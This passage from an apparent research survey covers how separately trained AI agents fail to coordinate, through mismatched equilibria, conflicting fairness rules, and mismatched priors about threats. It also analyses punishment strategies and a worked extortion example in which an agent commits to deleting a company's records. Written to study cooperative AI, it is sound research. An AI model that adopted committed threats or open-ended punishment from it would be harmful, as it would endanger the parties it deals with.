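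The same threat supports the other patterns. Under equal payoffs, a punished player's payoff falls from 0.89 to −1.5 or −1, and under equal gains, it falls by about 2.05 per round. In each case, a player does best to follow the pattern if it expects the other to follow it and punish departures.

Punishment can also support bad patterns. Suppose each player loses 5 in a crash, and the players take turns in 18 rounds out of 20 but deliberately crash in the other two. Their average payoffs are about 1.08 and −0.05, still above their low points. This pattern is also an equilibrium if each player punishes the other for yielding during a scheduled crash, although both would be better off without the crashes. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (2021) notes that this variety of equilibria is most striking in games that mix common and conflicting interests.

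### What happens when the patterns differ

Suppose player 1 expects to take turns while player 2 expects equal payoffs. In 38 rounds, player 1 plans to yield 19 times and player 2 plans to yield 14 times. Someone yields in at most 33 rounds, so they crash at least five times, even if they never both yield in the same round.

The first crash is likely to cause many more, because each player thinks the other has broken the agreed pattern and starts to punish. A punisher lost little when the other player gave way, but now both are punishing and neither yields. If the payoff from a crash is −5, each player gets that in every round until someone stops. Both would have done much better under either player's pattern.

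Some mismatches are less dangerous. If player 1 expects equal payoffs and player 2 expects to take turns, they plan to yield 24 and 19 times respectively. Together that is 43 yields for 38 rounds, so they can avoid every crash if the timing is right. Serious conflicts arise when each player expects a pattern that favours themselves. Even two players who agree to take turns can fail if each thinks the other should yield first. They crash in the first round, both yield in the second, and crash again in the third.

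Clifton's two populations of "fair" agents could fail this way when they meet. One developer's agents might learn to take turns, and another's might learn to equalise payoffs. Within each population, an agent that tries something else gets punished, so training reinforces whichever pattern emerged first. Both developers see high scores and no crashes. But neither population has encountered the other's pattern, and each has learned to treat a partner that doesn't yield when expected as a cheat.

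Clifton and Riché's agents learn to maximise the sum of both players' rewards, and use a statistical test to judge whether their partner is doing the same. In two test games, they cooperated with copies of themselves and discouraged partners designed to exploit them. But the test compares the partner's moves with only one way of cooperating, so a partner with a different but equally defensible idea of fairness could fail it and trigger punishment.

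### How players settle on one equilibrium

If Chicken were symmetric, with the same payoffs for both roles, taking turns would also equalise the payoffs and the gains from the low point, so the players would have little to argue about. With Clifton's unequal payoffs, these rules lead to different outcomes. Stastny and colleagues note more generally that disagreement over how to choose an outcome does not arise in purely cooperative games but is an important obstacle in asymmetric bargaining problems.

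Players can also use a shared coin flip. In the battery game, both agents could name $90 on heads and $70 on tails. Each company would earn 20 on average, compared with 7.5 in the equilibrium where each agent randomises separately. Neither agent gains by ignoring the coin, because their prices would then differ. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) notes that it can give players a higher joint payoff than independent randomisation. But the players first have to agree on the odds, and they may disagree about those just as they may about a pattern of turns. In Clifton's game, a fair coin gives the same averages as taking turns, so player 2 might ask for a coin that makes player 1 yield 12 times out of 19.

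A *convention* is a solution that people keep using because they expect others to use it, such as driving on the left. Conventions can also settle bargaining problems. If batteries have always sold for $90, the carmaker's agent may expect the other side to name $90 and have no better option than to name it too. This works only if both sides know the same convention, and agents from different developers may have learned different ones.

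Without a convention, people can sometimes coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. In an example from the economist Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, a later edition), two people have to meet in New York but can't discuss where. *Conflict and Cooperation Models* reports that most choose Grand Central Station at noon. People who know the city expect each other to think of that station, even though nothing in the payoffs singles it out.

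Focal points are less reliable when the payoffs are unequal. In Clifton's game, splitting the turns equally and equalising the payoffs both stand out, and each player has a reason to favour the option that gives it the higher payoff. Even if only one option stood out, the player it disadvantages might hold out for something better, and the other player might expect this and prepare for conflict.

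### Zero-shot coordination

Machine learning researchers have mostly studied equilibrium selection among agents with identical goals. In 2020, *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* proposed a task in which developers can agree on a general training method but must train their agents separately. The agents must then cooperate the first time they meet. In the simplest example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. An agent trained with a copy of itself learns to pull one of the nine, but an agent from a separate training run has only a one-in-nine chance of learning the same one, so the two score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever.

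The paper's training method, *other-play*, finds that lever by preventing agents from relying on arbitrary labels. During training, an agent plays with a copy of itself that sees a randomly relabelled version of the game. The method looks for the pair of strategies with the highest average score across all the relabellings:

$$\max_{s_1,\, s_2}\; \frac{1}{|\Phi|} \sum_{\phi \in \Phi} J\big(s_1, \phi(s_2)\big).$$

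Here $J$ is the shared score, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two players' strategies, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings $\phi$ that leave the game unchanged. An agent that always pulls "lever three" does badly because its partner's lever three is usually a different lever.

The researchers also tried other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25 in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints. The SAD agents described earlier averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from other SAD runs. Adding other-play raised the score with agents from other runs to 15.32, and adding both other-play and an extra training task about which cards were playable raised it to 22.07. In a small test, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

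Treutlein and colleagues found that several incompatible strategies can score equally well under other-play, so separately trained agents may choose different ones. Developers can prevent this by agreeing on a tie-breaking rule, but Treutlein and colleagues concluded that an arbitrary rule is the kind of prior arrangement that zero-shot coordination is supposed to do without.

Later researchers looked for more general methods. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner on a wide range of computer-generated tasks, and found that they worked better with real people than the agents they were compared with. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, blocked off parts of the game during training to expose agents to many kinds of imperfect partner.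 *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) added joint attention to other-play, as a cue that separately trained partners might both read.

Language models share a great deal of culture, but that hasn't always been enough for them to coordinate in these games. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested them on a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, or pay 5 to let Bob see the animal. With no agreed code, she should pay and secure a total of 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, treated "light on" as the usual signal for "cat", while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "dog" as the natural reading. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average, but consistently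 paid to show Bob the animal when both received the same written principles for coordination.

Newer systems do much better when they can write and test a program before playing. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to write programs that would work with unfamiliar partners, but let them test the programs only in self-play. In one kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked V2, where partners have to form a convention as they play, earlier methods scored between −81 and 6 with partners from separate training runs. The coding agents' programs scored between 155 and 172. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together.

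The two studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models coordinate better. Hayler and colleagues found no reliable improvement, while Chirra and colleagues found that stronger models wrote better programs. The chance to test and revise a program may explain part of the difference. Either way, pure coordination now looks much more tractable than it did in 2020. But in all of these games the players share a single score, so an agent never has to accept less for itself to reach agreement.

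### When learning agents want different outcomes

Learning is harder when agents prefer different equilibria. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), agents could see each other's strategies and anticipate how their opponent would learn. They reliably learned to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, each tried to push the other towards its own preferred equilibrium, which sometimes led to the worst possible outcome. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024) helps explain such failures. Some learning algorithms in effect make an agent a leader, which commits to a move and expects the other player to adapt. This works in Chicken when only one player leads, but the players crash if both do.

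Many standard tests would not reveal this problem. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the repeated dilemmas researchers usually study have a single, clear cooperative outcome. Even Chicken can have one. In Baumann's version, each player gets 3 if both yield but would average only 2.5 by taking turns yielding, so both yielding is the obvious compromise.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) presents a test with real bargaining problems, based on the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers fight over supply centres. In the new version, a power earns points each year for the supply centres it holds beyond the number of its military units, so everyone can gain by disarming as long as nobody attacks.

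Mukobi and colleagues proved that a simplified map with at least six players has many equilibria. In each one, every player occupies the neutral centre next to its home, and all of them disarm in the same year. They can disarm in almost any year, because the others will seize the centres of anyone who breaks the plan. The exception is two years before the end, when the others would have too little time to retaliate. Disarming earlier is better for everyone, so the players agree on which of these equilibria is best.

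That agreement disappears when the map has an extra player and two players border the same neutral centre, which either can take before everyone disarms. Mukobi and colleagues proved that both outcomes are Pareto-efficient Nash equilibria, and each of the two players prefers the one in which it gets the centre. Their proof covers only the simplified map, but they expect similar disputes on the full board, for example between Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy over four neutral centres in the Balkans.

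Language models have also played the full game. GPT-4, the best of the models tested in 2023, achieved high scores when it controlled all seven powers, mainly because they disarmed. But a single attacker could exploit the other powers, which often trusted it long after it had turned hostile. GPT-4's agents had reached a cooperative outcome without the threat of punishment that would make it stable. The peaceful games also provide little evidence about whether separately developed agents would agree on how to divide territory, because the same model played every power.

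## Different ideas of fairness and what they cost

The patterns of turns in Clifton's game of Chicken follow from general rules for dividing gains. Taking turns gives the highest product of the two players' gains over their low points. Equalising those gains makes the smaller gain as large as possible. Maximising only the total payoff would require player 2 to yield in every round, because the payoffs then add up to 4 rather than 0.5. Player 2 would get −1 per round, the same as it could get against a player that never yields.

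Economists have compared fairness rules since John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. A developer who wants an agent to be "fair" has to choose one of them, at least implicitly, and another developer may choose differently.

### Four rules for dividing gains

Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the players' payoffs from an agreement, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be their payoffs if talks fail. Stastny and colleagues compare four rules for choosing among the Pareto-efficient agreements.

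| Rule | Agreement it selects |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The highest $V_1 + V_2$ |
| Egalitarian | The highest $\min\{V_1 - d_1,\; V_2 - d_2\}$ |
| Nash | The highest $(V_1 - d_1)(V_2 - d_2)$ |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The one where $\dfrac{V_1 - d_1}{V_2 - d_2} = \dfrac{V_1^* - d_1}{V_2^* - d_2}$ |

Here $V_i^*$ is the most that player $i$ could get from any agreement, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same fraction of their best possible gain.

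The fairness rules lead to different outcomes in a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players choose a concert separately, and each gets nothing unless they choose the same one. In the asymmetric version, player 1's preference for Bach is stronger than player 2's preference for Stravinsky.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
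| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The utilitarian rule selects Bach, where the total is 5 rather than 4. The egalitarian rule selects Stravinsky, where the worse-off player gets 2 rather than 1. The players could also toss a fair coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The Nash rule selects the coin, since the product of the payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 at either concert. If the coin lands on Bach with probability $p$, the product is

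$$(2 + 2p)(2 - p) = 4 + 2p - 2p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also selects the fair coin in this game. Player 1 could get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, so player 1 should get twice as much.

### What separates the rules

All four rules select efficient outcomes and are *impartial*, meaning it makes no difference which player we call player 1. They differ in three other properties, which economists call axioms.

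| Property | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one player's payoffs changes nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing an option that the rule did not select changes nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Better options never leave a player worse off | No | Yes | No | Only if each player's best payoff stays the same |

Suppose player 2's developer had used a reward scale ten times larger, so that Bach is worth 10 to player 2 and Stravinsky 20. Player 2's preferences are the same as before, but the utilitarian rule now selects Stravinsky, because the payoffs total 22 there and 14 at Bach. The egalitarian rule now selects Bach, because the lower payoff is 4 there and 2 at Stravinsky. The other two rules still select the fair coin. Developers set the scale of a reinforcement learner's rewards more or less arbitrarily, so two companies could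 both adopt the utilitarian rule and still disagree about which outcome it selects.

The Nash rule satisfies the second property, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't. Suppose the players can't use a coin that picks Bach more than half the time. The fair coin is still available, and the Nash rule still selects it. But player 1's best possible payoff has dropped from 4 to 3, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now selects a coin that picks Bach two times in seven and gives the players about 2.57 and 1.71.

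To illustrate the third property, *resource monotonicity*, suppose two players can reach payoffs of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (5, 7), or any lottery over these. The Nash rule selects (5, 7). If (10, 5) also becomes possible, the Nash rule selects that instead, so adding a good option lowers player 2's payoff from 7 to 5. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the same change raises both players' payoffs from about 5.8 to 6.7.

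As Baumann notes, the Nash rule is the only efficient and impartial rule with the first two properties, so anyone who also wants the third has to give up efficiency, impartiality or one of the first two. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique rule, so the axioms clarify the choice between rules but don't settle it.

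There are other reasons to favour the Nash rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that if two agents take turns proposing a split, and each refusal shrinks the prize, the split they reach approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. The rule therefore also describes what self-interested bargainers might do. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* treats it as a compromise between the two ideals that is closer to the utilitarian one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers but rejects rescaling everyone's utilities before adding them up, and concludes that the Nash solution may be a good focal point.

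The utilitarian rule can leave a player worse off than no deal would. If player 2 could get 1.5 by staying at home, the rule would still send both players to hear Bach. Baumann notes that economists, for this reason, don't usually count the rule as a bargaining solution.

Even agents that reject both simple rules could fail to agree. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives an example in which a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse agent split a prize. If the risk-averse agent's utility is the square root of its share, the Nash rule gives it 33% and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it 38%. If the risk-neutral agent follows the Nash rule and asks for 67%, while the other follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and asks for 38%, their demands add up to 105% of the prize.

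### How two fair agents can end up with nothing

Stastny and colleagues use the term *normative disagreement* for cases where developers have separately trained agents according to inconsistent welfare functions. In the asymmetric game, a utilitarian agent always chooses Bach and an egalitarian agent always chooses Stravinsky, so they both get zero when they meet. An agent that follows the coin does a little better because it matches either of the others half the time. With a partner as player 2, the average payoffs would be (2, 0.5) if the partner is utilitarian and (1, 1) if it is egalitarian.

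Greed isn't necessary for this failure, though it may be involved when player 1 is the utilitarian and player 2 the egalitarian, since each player's rule then favours its own company. If they swap rules, each holds out for the other's favourite concert and they still get nothing.

Welfare functions rule out some demands. Suppose the two equilibria were worth (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers the second, but it has a lower total, more inequality and a much lower payoff for the worse-off player. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial welfare function would select it. In a symmetric game with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial function selects a fair coin flip between the two outcomes, if one is available.

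### The experiment with reinforcement learners

Stastny and colleagues tested this in four games. Two of them, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Both therefore do best if each collects only coins of its own colour.

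The other two games are asymmetric bargaining problems. The first is a repeated version of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game. Neither player can gain from a mismatch, so neither is tempted to cheat. The second is a modified Coin Game. Both players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to take it, while a "disagreement coin" is available only to the player of the matching colour. The players' total payoff is highest if they always take the cooperation coins, but one player benefits more from these. A rule that penalises inequality therefore lets the other player sometimes take a disagreement coin.

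The researchers trained agents with two algorithms. One of them, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), does not explicitly encode any idea of fairness. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour as if its partner will stay the same, while a LOLA agent also estimates how its adjustment will affect what the partner learns next. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this tends to produce cooperation.

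The other algorithm, *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT), takes a welfare function as input. It trains a cooperative strategy that maximises this function and another strategy that punishes the partner. During play, the agent compares the partner's moves with what the cooperative strategy would have done. If the partner has gained too much by departing from that strategy, the agent switches to punishment for a while. Some agents used the utilitarian function, and others used an "inequity-averse" function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards.

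The researchers tested the trained agents in self-play and in cross-play, and divided the cross-play pairs into those with the same welfare function and those with different ones. LOLA agents don't have an explicit welfare function, so the researchers sorted them by the outcomes they had learned to reach.

To score a pair of agents, Stastny and colleagues did not want to assume that any one rule was correct. For each welfare function $w$ used in that game, they measured how far the pair had got from a breakdown of cooperation, which counts as 0, towards the best possible result, which counts as 1. The pair's score is the highest of these figures:

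$$\text{score} = \max_{w}\; \frac{w_{\text{pair}} - w_{\text{breakdown}}}{w_{\text{best}} - w_{\text{breakdown}}}.$$

A pair that always chooses Bach scores 1 because it does as well as possible by the utilitarian standard. A pair that always fails to coordinate scores 0. The test is generous because a pair can score 1 by satisfying either idea of fairness.

In the two games with an obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents in Bach or Stravinsky learned different efficient outcomes in different training runs and failed when the researchers paired them across runs.

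The size of the loss also depended on which player held which rule. In the modified Coin Game, two utilitarian amTFT agents scored 0.82 and two inequity-averse ones scored 0.95. A utilitarian first player with an inequity-averse second player scored 0.12, but the reverse pairing scored 0.92. This is probably because conflict arises only when the player who benefits less wants to take extra coins and the other won't allow it. In the first mixed pairing, the inequity-averse player took extra coins to make the outcome fairer, and the utilitarian player punished this as cheating. In the second, the inequity-averse player would have allowed the utilitarian player to take extra coins, but the utilitarian player didn't try to.

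The experiment is good evidence that different ideas of fairness can cause a breakdown by themselves, but weak evidence of how often this would happen. The researchers discarded some training runs, including runs in which agents trained on the utilitarian function learned the egalitarian outcome instead. LOLA agents in the modified Coin Game nearly all learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, so the ones labelled "utilitarian" were not very different and lost little. The agents were also small reinforcement learners with full knowledge of each other's rewards, playing toy games with no way to discuss what was fair.

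### Later tests with language models

Language models can at least talk about fairness, but the early results were not encouraging. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 played repeated Bach or Stravinsky and chose its own favourite in every round. People usually learn to take turns. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models with each other and found that pairs containing the smallest (8 billion parameters) failed to alternate. That model also had trouble playing against itself, so the cause was probably a lack of skill rather than a different idea of fairness.

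Two 2026 studies come closer to the original design by giving agents different aims, stated in words. In *Sharing the Road*, agents with either fairness-oriented or aggressive objectives bargained over road space for automated and human-driven cars. Fairness-oriented objectives seem to have made agreement easier, but when only one agent had such an objective, the result depended on which side that agent represented. Two aggressive agents could use the road efficiently if they agreed. Some negotiations ended in persistent deadlock.

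*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) gave agents different ethical frameworks and had them negotiate over how to allocate resources. The agents did not reliably behave as instructed. On one measure, an agent told to be utilitarian scored 5.170, while an agent told to give priority to the worse-off scored 5.541. Language models with different instructions may therefore disagree less than their instructions suggest, or in a different way. Their built-in standards also matter. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that language models rank notions of fairness as people do but set a higher threshold for what counts as fair.

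Current models also reach many bad deals without any deadlock. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested them on 160 buying and selling tasks. Claude came close to an efficient agreement in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. These figures fell to 8.5% and 8.1% when the study also required a reasonably high Nash product, which on an efficient deal means that neither side takes more than about 72% of the gains.

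Further training could make matters worse. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning pushed several open-source models towards greedy play in all its test games. The researchers then used a later method related to LOLA to look for strategies that cooperate without being easy to exploit.

### Agents that can switch between rules

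Stastny and colleagues proposed *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. They define a norm as a prescribed behaviour, a test for whether someone has departed from it, and a punishment for doing so. In Bach or Stravinsky, for example, a norm could be "always choose Bach, and if the other player doesn't, keep choosing Bach".

They built a simple version by giving amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with a function from its set and watches its partner. If the partner's behaviour fits a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own set and continues with the function it gets. It punishes only if it concludes that the partner is cheating. Checking for a different welfare function before punishing matters because the original algorithm could mistake a partner with a different idea of fairness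 for a cheat.

In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the agents' sets had no function in common. Suppose two agents both accept the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions. Each picks one at random, with equal chances, and they redraw independently until they match. Each draw has a 50% chance of matching, so on average they fail once before they agree. With ten shared functions, they would fail nine times on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest that an agent with many options should favour the ones its partner is likely to use.

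Flexibility also helped in the modified Coin Game. The worst pair, with a utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player, had scored 0.12. Giving the second player both functions raised the score to 0.69, and giving them to the first player instead raised it to 0.91.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) tests every agent in a training population with every other to find which conventions work together, and allows for adaptive agents that follow different conventions with different partners. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer the rules that others already follow and then follow them too. This is useful for a newcomer to an established group, but two strangers with different norms have no shared rule to learn.

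Others can exploit an agent's flexibility. An agent that accepts both functions will end up following the inequity-averse one whenever its partner accepts only that one. If the partner won't change, this is still better than conflict. But the partner's developer may have made its agent rigid because it expected the agent to meet flexible ones.

Choosing between rigid and flexible agents is then a move in the companies' learning game. Suppose that in Bach or Stravinsky, company 1's rigid agent accepts only the utilitarian rule and company 2's accepts only the egalitarian rule. Flexible agents accept both, and two of them settle on each rule half the time. Ignoring the few rounds they lose while searching, the companies' average payoffs are:

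| | Company 2 flexible | Company 2 rigid |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Company 1 rigid | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, in which deploying a rigid agent is like refusing to swerve. In the equilibrium where both developers choose at random, each deploys a rigid agent a third of the time, so in one encounter out of nine both agents are rigid and get nothing. Stastny and colleagues allow for higher-order norms, which govern how agents resolve disagreements about norms, but developers could disagree about those as well.

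They also argue that no design can remove this tradeoff. If player 2's agent plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to Stravinsky, player 1 can't get more than 2 against it, since otherwise player 1 would gain by deviating. For the same reason, player 2 can't get more than 1 against player 1's agent if it plays its part in an equilibrium that leads to Bach. When these two agents meet, they can get at most (2, 1), even though a fair coin would give them (3, 1.5). An agent that does better with such partners is no longer playing its part in an equilibrium, so someone can gain by exploiting it.

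The agents may do much worse than (2, 1) if they punish harshly. Stastny and colleagues prove that in some repeated games, two agents with different welfare functions can end up punishing each other forever. Baumann therefore recommends agents that punish in proportion to the offence and can still get part of the benefit when full cooperation isn't possible.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers

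Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI safety researcher, proposed a way to do this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He suggests accepting a deal you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the deal you consider fair. In his example, you think payoffs of (12, 12) are fair, the other agent thinks (11, 13) is fair, and without a deal you both get 8. If you accept (11, 13), you encourage others to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. But you can safely accept (10, 11), because the other agent gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have got under the deal you consider fair.

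There may be no suitable deal in between, in which case an agent can accept or refuse at random. Suppose we have 100 to divide, I think 50 each is fair, and you offer me 40. If I accept with a probability just under 5/6, you expect slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so you gain nothing by making the low offer. For any offer $q$ below 50, the acceptance probability has to satisfy

$$p(q) < \frac{50}{100 - q}.$$

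In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky compares this rule with what people do in experiments where one person proposes a split of $10 and the other can only accept or refuse. The table scales those results up to a split of 100.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule (just under) | Responder's average | Average amount lost | People's acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 96% |
| 40 | 83% | 33 | 17 | 79% |
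| 30 | 71% | 21 | 29 | 45% |
| 20 | 63% | 13 | 38 | 27% |
| 10 | 56% | 6 | 44 | 20% |

The rule wastes little when agents disagree only slightly about what is fair. If a proposer offers 49 to a responder that thinks 50 is fair, the responder refuses about 2% of the time, whereas if it always refused unfair offers, the two agents would lose the whole 100. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adds that a low offer could be an honest mistake, which is a reason not to retaliate with full force. The rule also protects a proposer from a responder that insists on 90. The proposer can offer 90 just over half the time and otherwise make an offer that the responder will refuse, so the responder expects no more than 50.

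Under this rule, when you offer 40, about 17 of the 100 is lost on average. I get about 7 less than if I simply accepted, and you get about 10 less. Some loss may be unavoidable. According to Yudkowsky, the researcher Stuart Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give agents no reason to lie about what they want.

In a comment on the original post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful scheme in which each player's idea of fairness determines only what the other player gets. If I think 50 each is fair and you think you should have 60, you get the 50 I consider fair for you and I get the 40 you consider fair for me, so only 10 is lost. Another commenter objected that you would then have no reason to give me 40 rather than nothing, since your own payoff doesn't depend on it. Even slight spite or carelessness could ruin the result. Under Yudkowsky's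 rule, every reduction in my share also reduces your payoff, and if that penalty is very small, the outcome approaches Armstrong's.

In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 thinks Stravinsky is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, player 2 goes along with Bach just under half the time, and the average payoffs are about (2, 0.5). Armstrong's scheme gives (2, 1), the most that Stastny and colleagues' bound allows. The players could get that result by choosing Bach together in a third of the rounds, choosing Stravinsky together in another third, and deliberately making different choices in the rest.

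*Cooperative Oracles* later formalised Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. But the rule takes the idea of a fair outcome as given. It makes disagreement about fairness less costly without saying who is right, and it works only under certain conditions:

- The proposer has to expect the refusal. Once an offer of 40 is on the table, I would be better off taking it, so I need some way to show in advance that I will sometimes refuse.
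- A refusal has to be final. If you can offer 40 a second time, I will accept at least one of the offers about 97% of the time, and you expect 58. You could also take the same offer to someone else, and Yudkowsky says that an agent has to allow for such alternatives.
- There can't be too many softer agents around. Suppose most agents accept an offer of 30 with 70% probability, but some accept it with 90%. If more than 1 agent in 14 is of the softer kind, making the low offer to everyone becomes profitable. Yudkowsky suggests that this may be why people refuse such offers more often than his rule requires.

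Following the rule also means accepting a small chance of total failure, which is easier to defend for a battery sale than for a war. Suppose a breakdown leaves each side with a loss of 100 instead of zero. I then need to refuse your offer of 40 only about 6% of the time to make it unprofitable. That is far less often than before, but each refusal still leads to the disaster that both of us wanted to avoid.

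## How mismatched priors lead to executed threats

Two agents can agree on what would be fair and still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about the facts. These facts are often about the agents themselves, such as their costs, their other options and whether they mean what they say. The prior selection problem arises in such disagreements.

### Whether anyone can choose a prior

Clifton acknowledges that selecting a prior sounds odd, because a prior is a belief and it seems wrong to change a belief without new evidence. An agent that thinks its rival is probably bluffing can't decide to think otherwise just because that would make negotiations easier.

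Jesse Clifton argues that the same evidence can leave several priors reasonable. In *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, he mentions two good reasons, other than observations, that an agent can have to revise its prior. It may become aware of a possibility it had not considered, or it may reflect on the principles for setting priors.

The developer of an AI system influences its prior before it interacts with any other agent, often without meaning to. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) tested language models with 50 differently worded prompts asking for the result of a coin flip. Every model favoured heads, some of them strongly, which the paper attributes to the models' initial training. Making a model larger did not substantially change its prior. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) describes a way to infer such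 stable priors from a model's answers, so developers may be able to find out what priors their models have.

Developers can also change a model's beliefs on purpose. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, studied small models that recommend flights by inferring a user's preferences from earlier choices. They trained one version of a model on the flights that users actually preferred, and another on the recommendations of an ideal reasoner that was uncertain about the user. The second version agreed with the ideal reasoner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the first, and the two held measurably different beliefs about users. The researchers could also give the second version a particular prior about a user by altering its internal states, and this prior partly carried over to its recommendations.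 Flight preferences are very different from a willingness to carry out threats, but an agent has to infer both from behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that language models start with different assumptions about other AIs. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player should guess about 33 if it expects the others to guess at random, and 0 if it expects everyone to reason perfectly. When told that their opponents were other AI models, 12 models typically guessed 0. Nine guessed lower than they did against people but did not settle on 0, and seven showed no consistent difference between human and AI opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models of the same generation, fell into different groups. The guesses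 are only a rough measure of a model's assumptions about its opponents, because a model might guess 0 after memorizing the textbook answer.

### A threat that both sides regret

Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* uses a threat to show why different priors can be dangerous. One agent, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target, and threatens to do something terrible if the Target refuses. The Threatener is a *Commitment type* if it can bind itself to carry out the threat, and a *Non-Commitment type* if it can only bluff. The Target doesn't know which type it is facing.

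Suppose the Threatener controls a company's records, like the attacker in the earlier example, and demands $4 million. Losing the records would cost the company $10 million. A committed Threatener installs software that will automatically delete the records if the money doesn't arrive, while a bluffer does nothing if the company refuses. The company's agent, the Target, assigns probability $p_{Ta}$ to the Threatener being committed. In millions of dollars, paying costs 4 and refusing costs $10\,p_{Ta}$ on average, so the Target pays if $p_{Ta}$ is above 0.4.

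The attacker knows its own type, but it has to guess how seriously the Target will take the threat. Let $p_{Th}$ be the attacker's guess about $p_{Ta}$. We assume that deleting the records would also cost the attacker $3 million, perhaps because the police would then pursue it. A committed attacker therefore makes the threat only if it expects the Target to pay, which means only if $p_{Th}$ is above 0.4. It makes the threat, meets a refusal and has to carry the threat out when

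$$p_{Th} \;>\; \frac{V_{Ta}(\text{give in})}{V_{Ta}(\text{carry out})} = \frac{-4}{-10} = 0.4 \;>\; p_{Ta},$$

where $V_{Ta}$ is the Target's payoff. The inequality in Clifton's post simplifies to the left half alone, which determines whether the attacker makes the threat. The Target refuses only if the right half holds too.

| Attacker's guess, $p_{Th}$ | Target's estimate, $p_{Ta}$ | What a committed attacker and the Target do |
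|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The attacker makes no threat |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The attacker makes the threat and the Target pays |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | The attacker makes the threat, the Target refuses, and the software deletes the records |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | The attacker makes no threat, although it would have worked |

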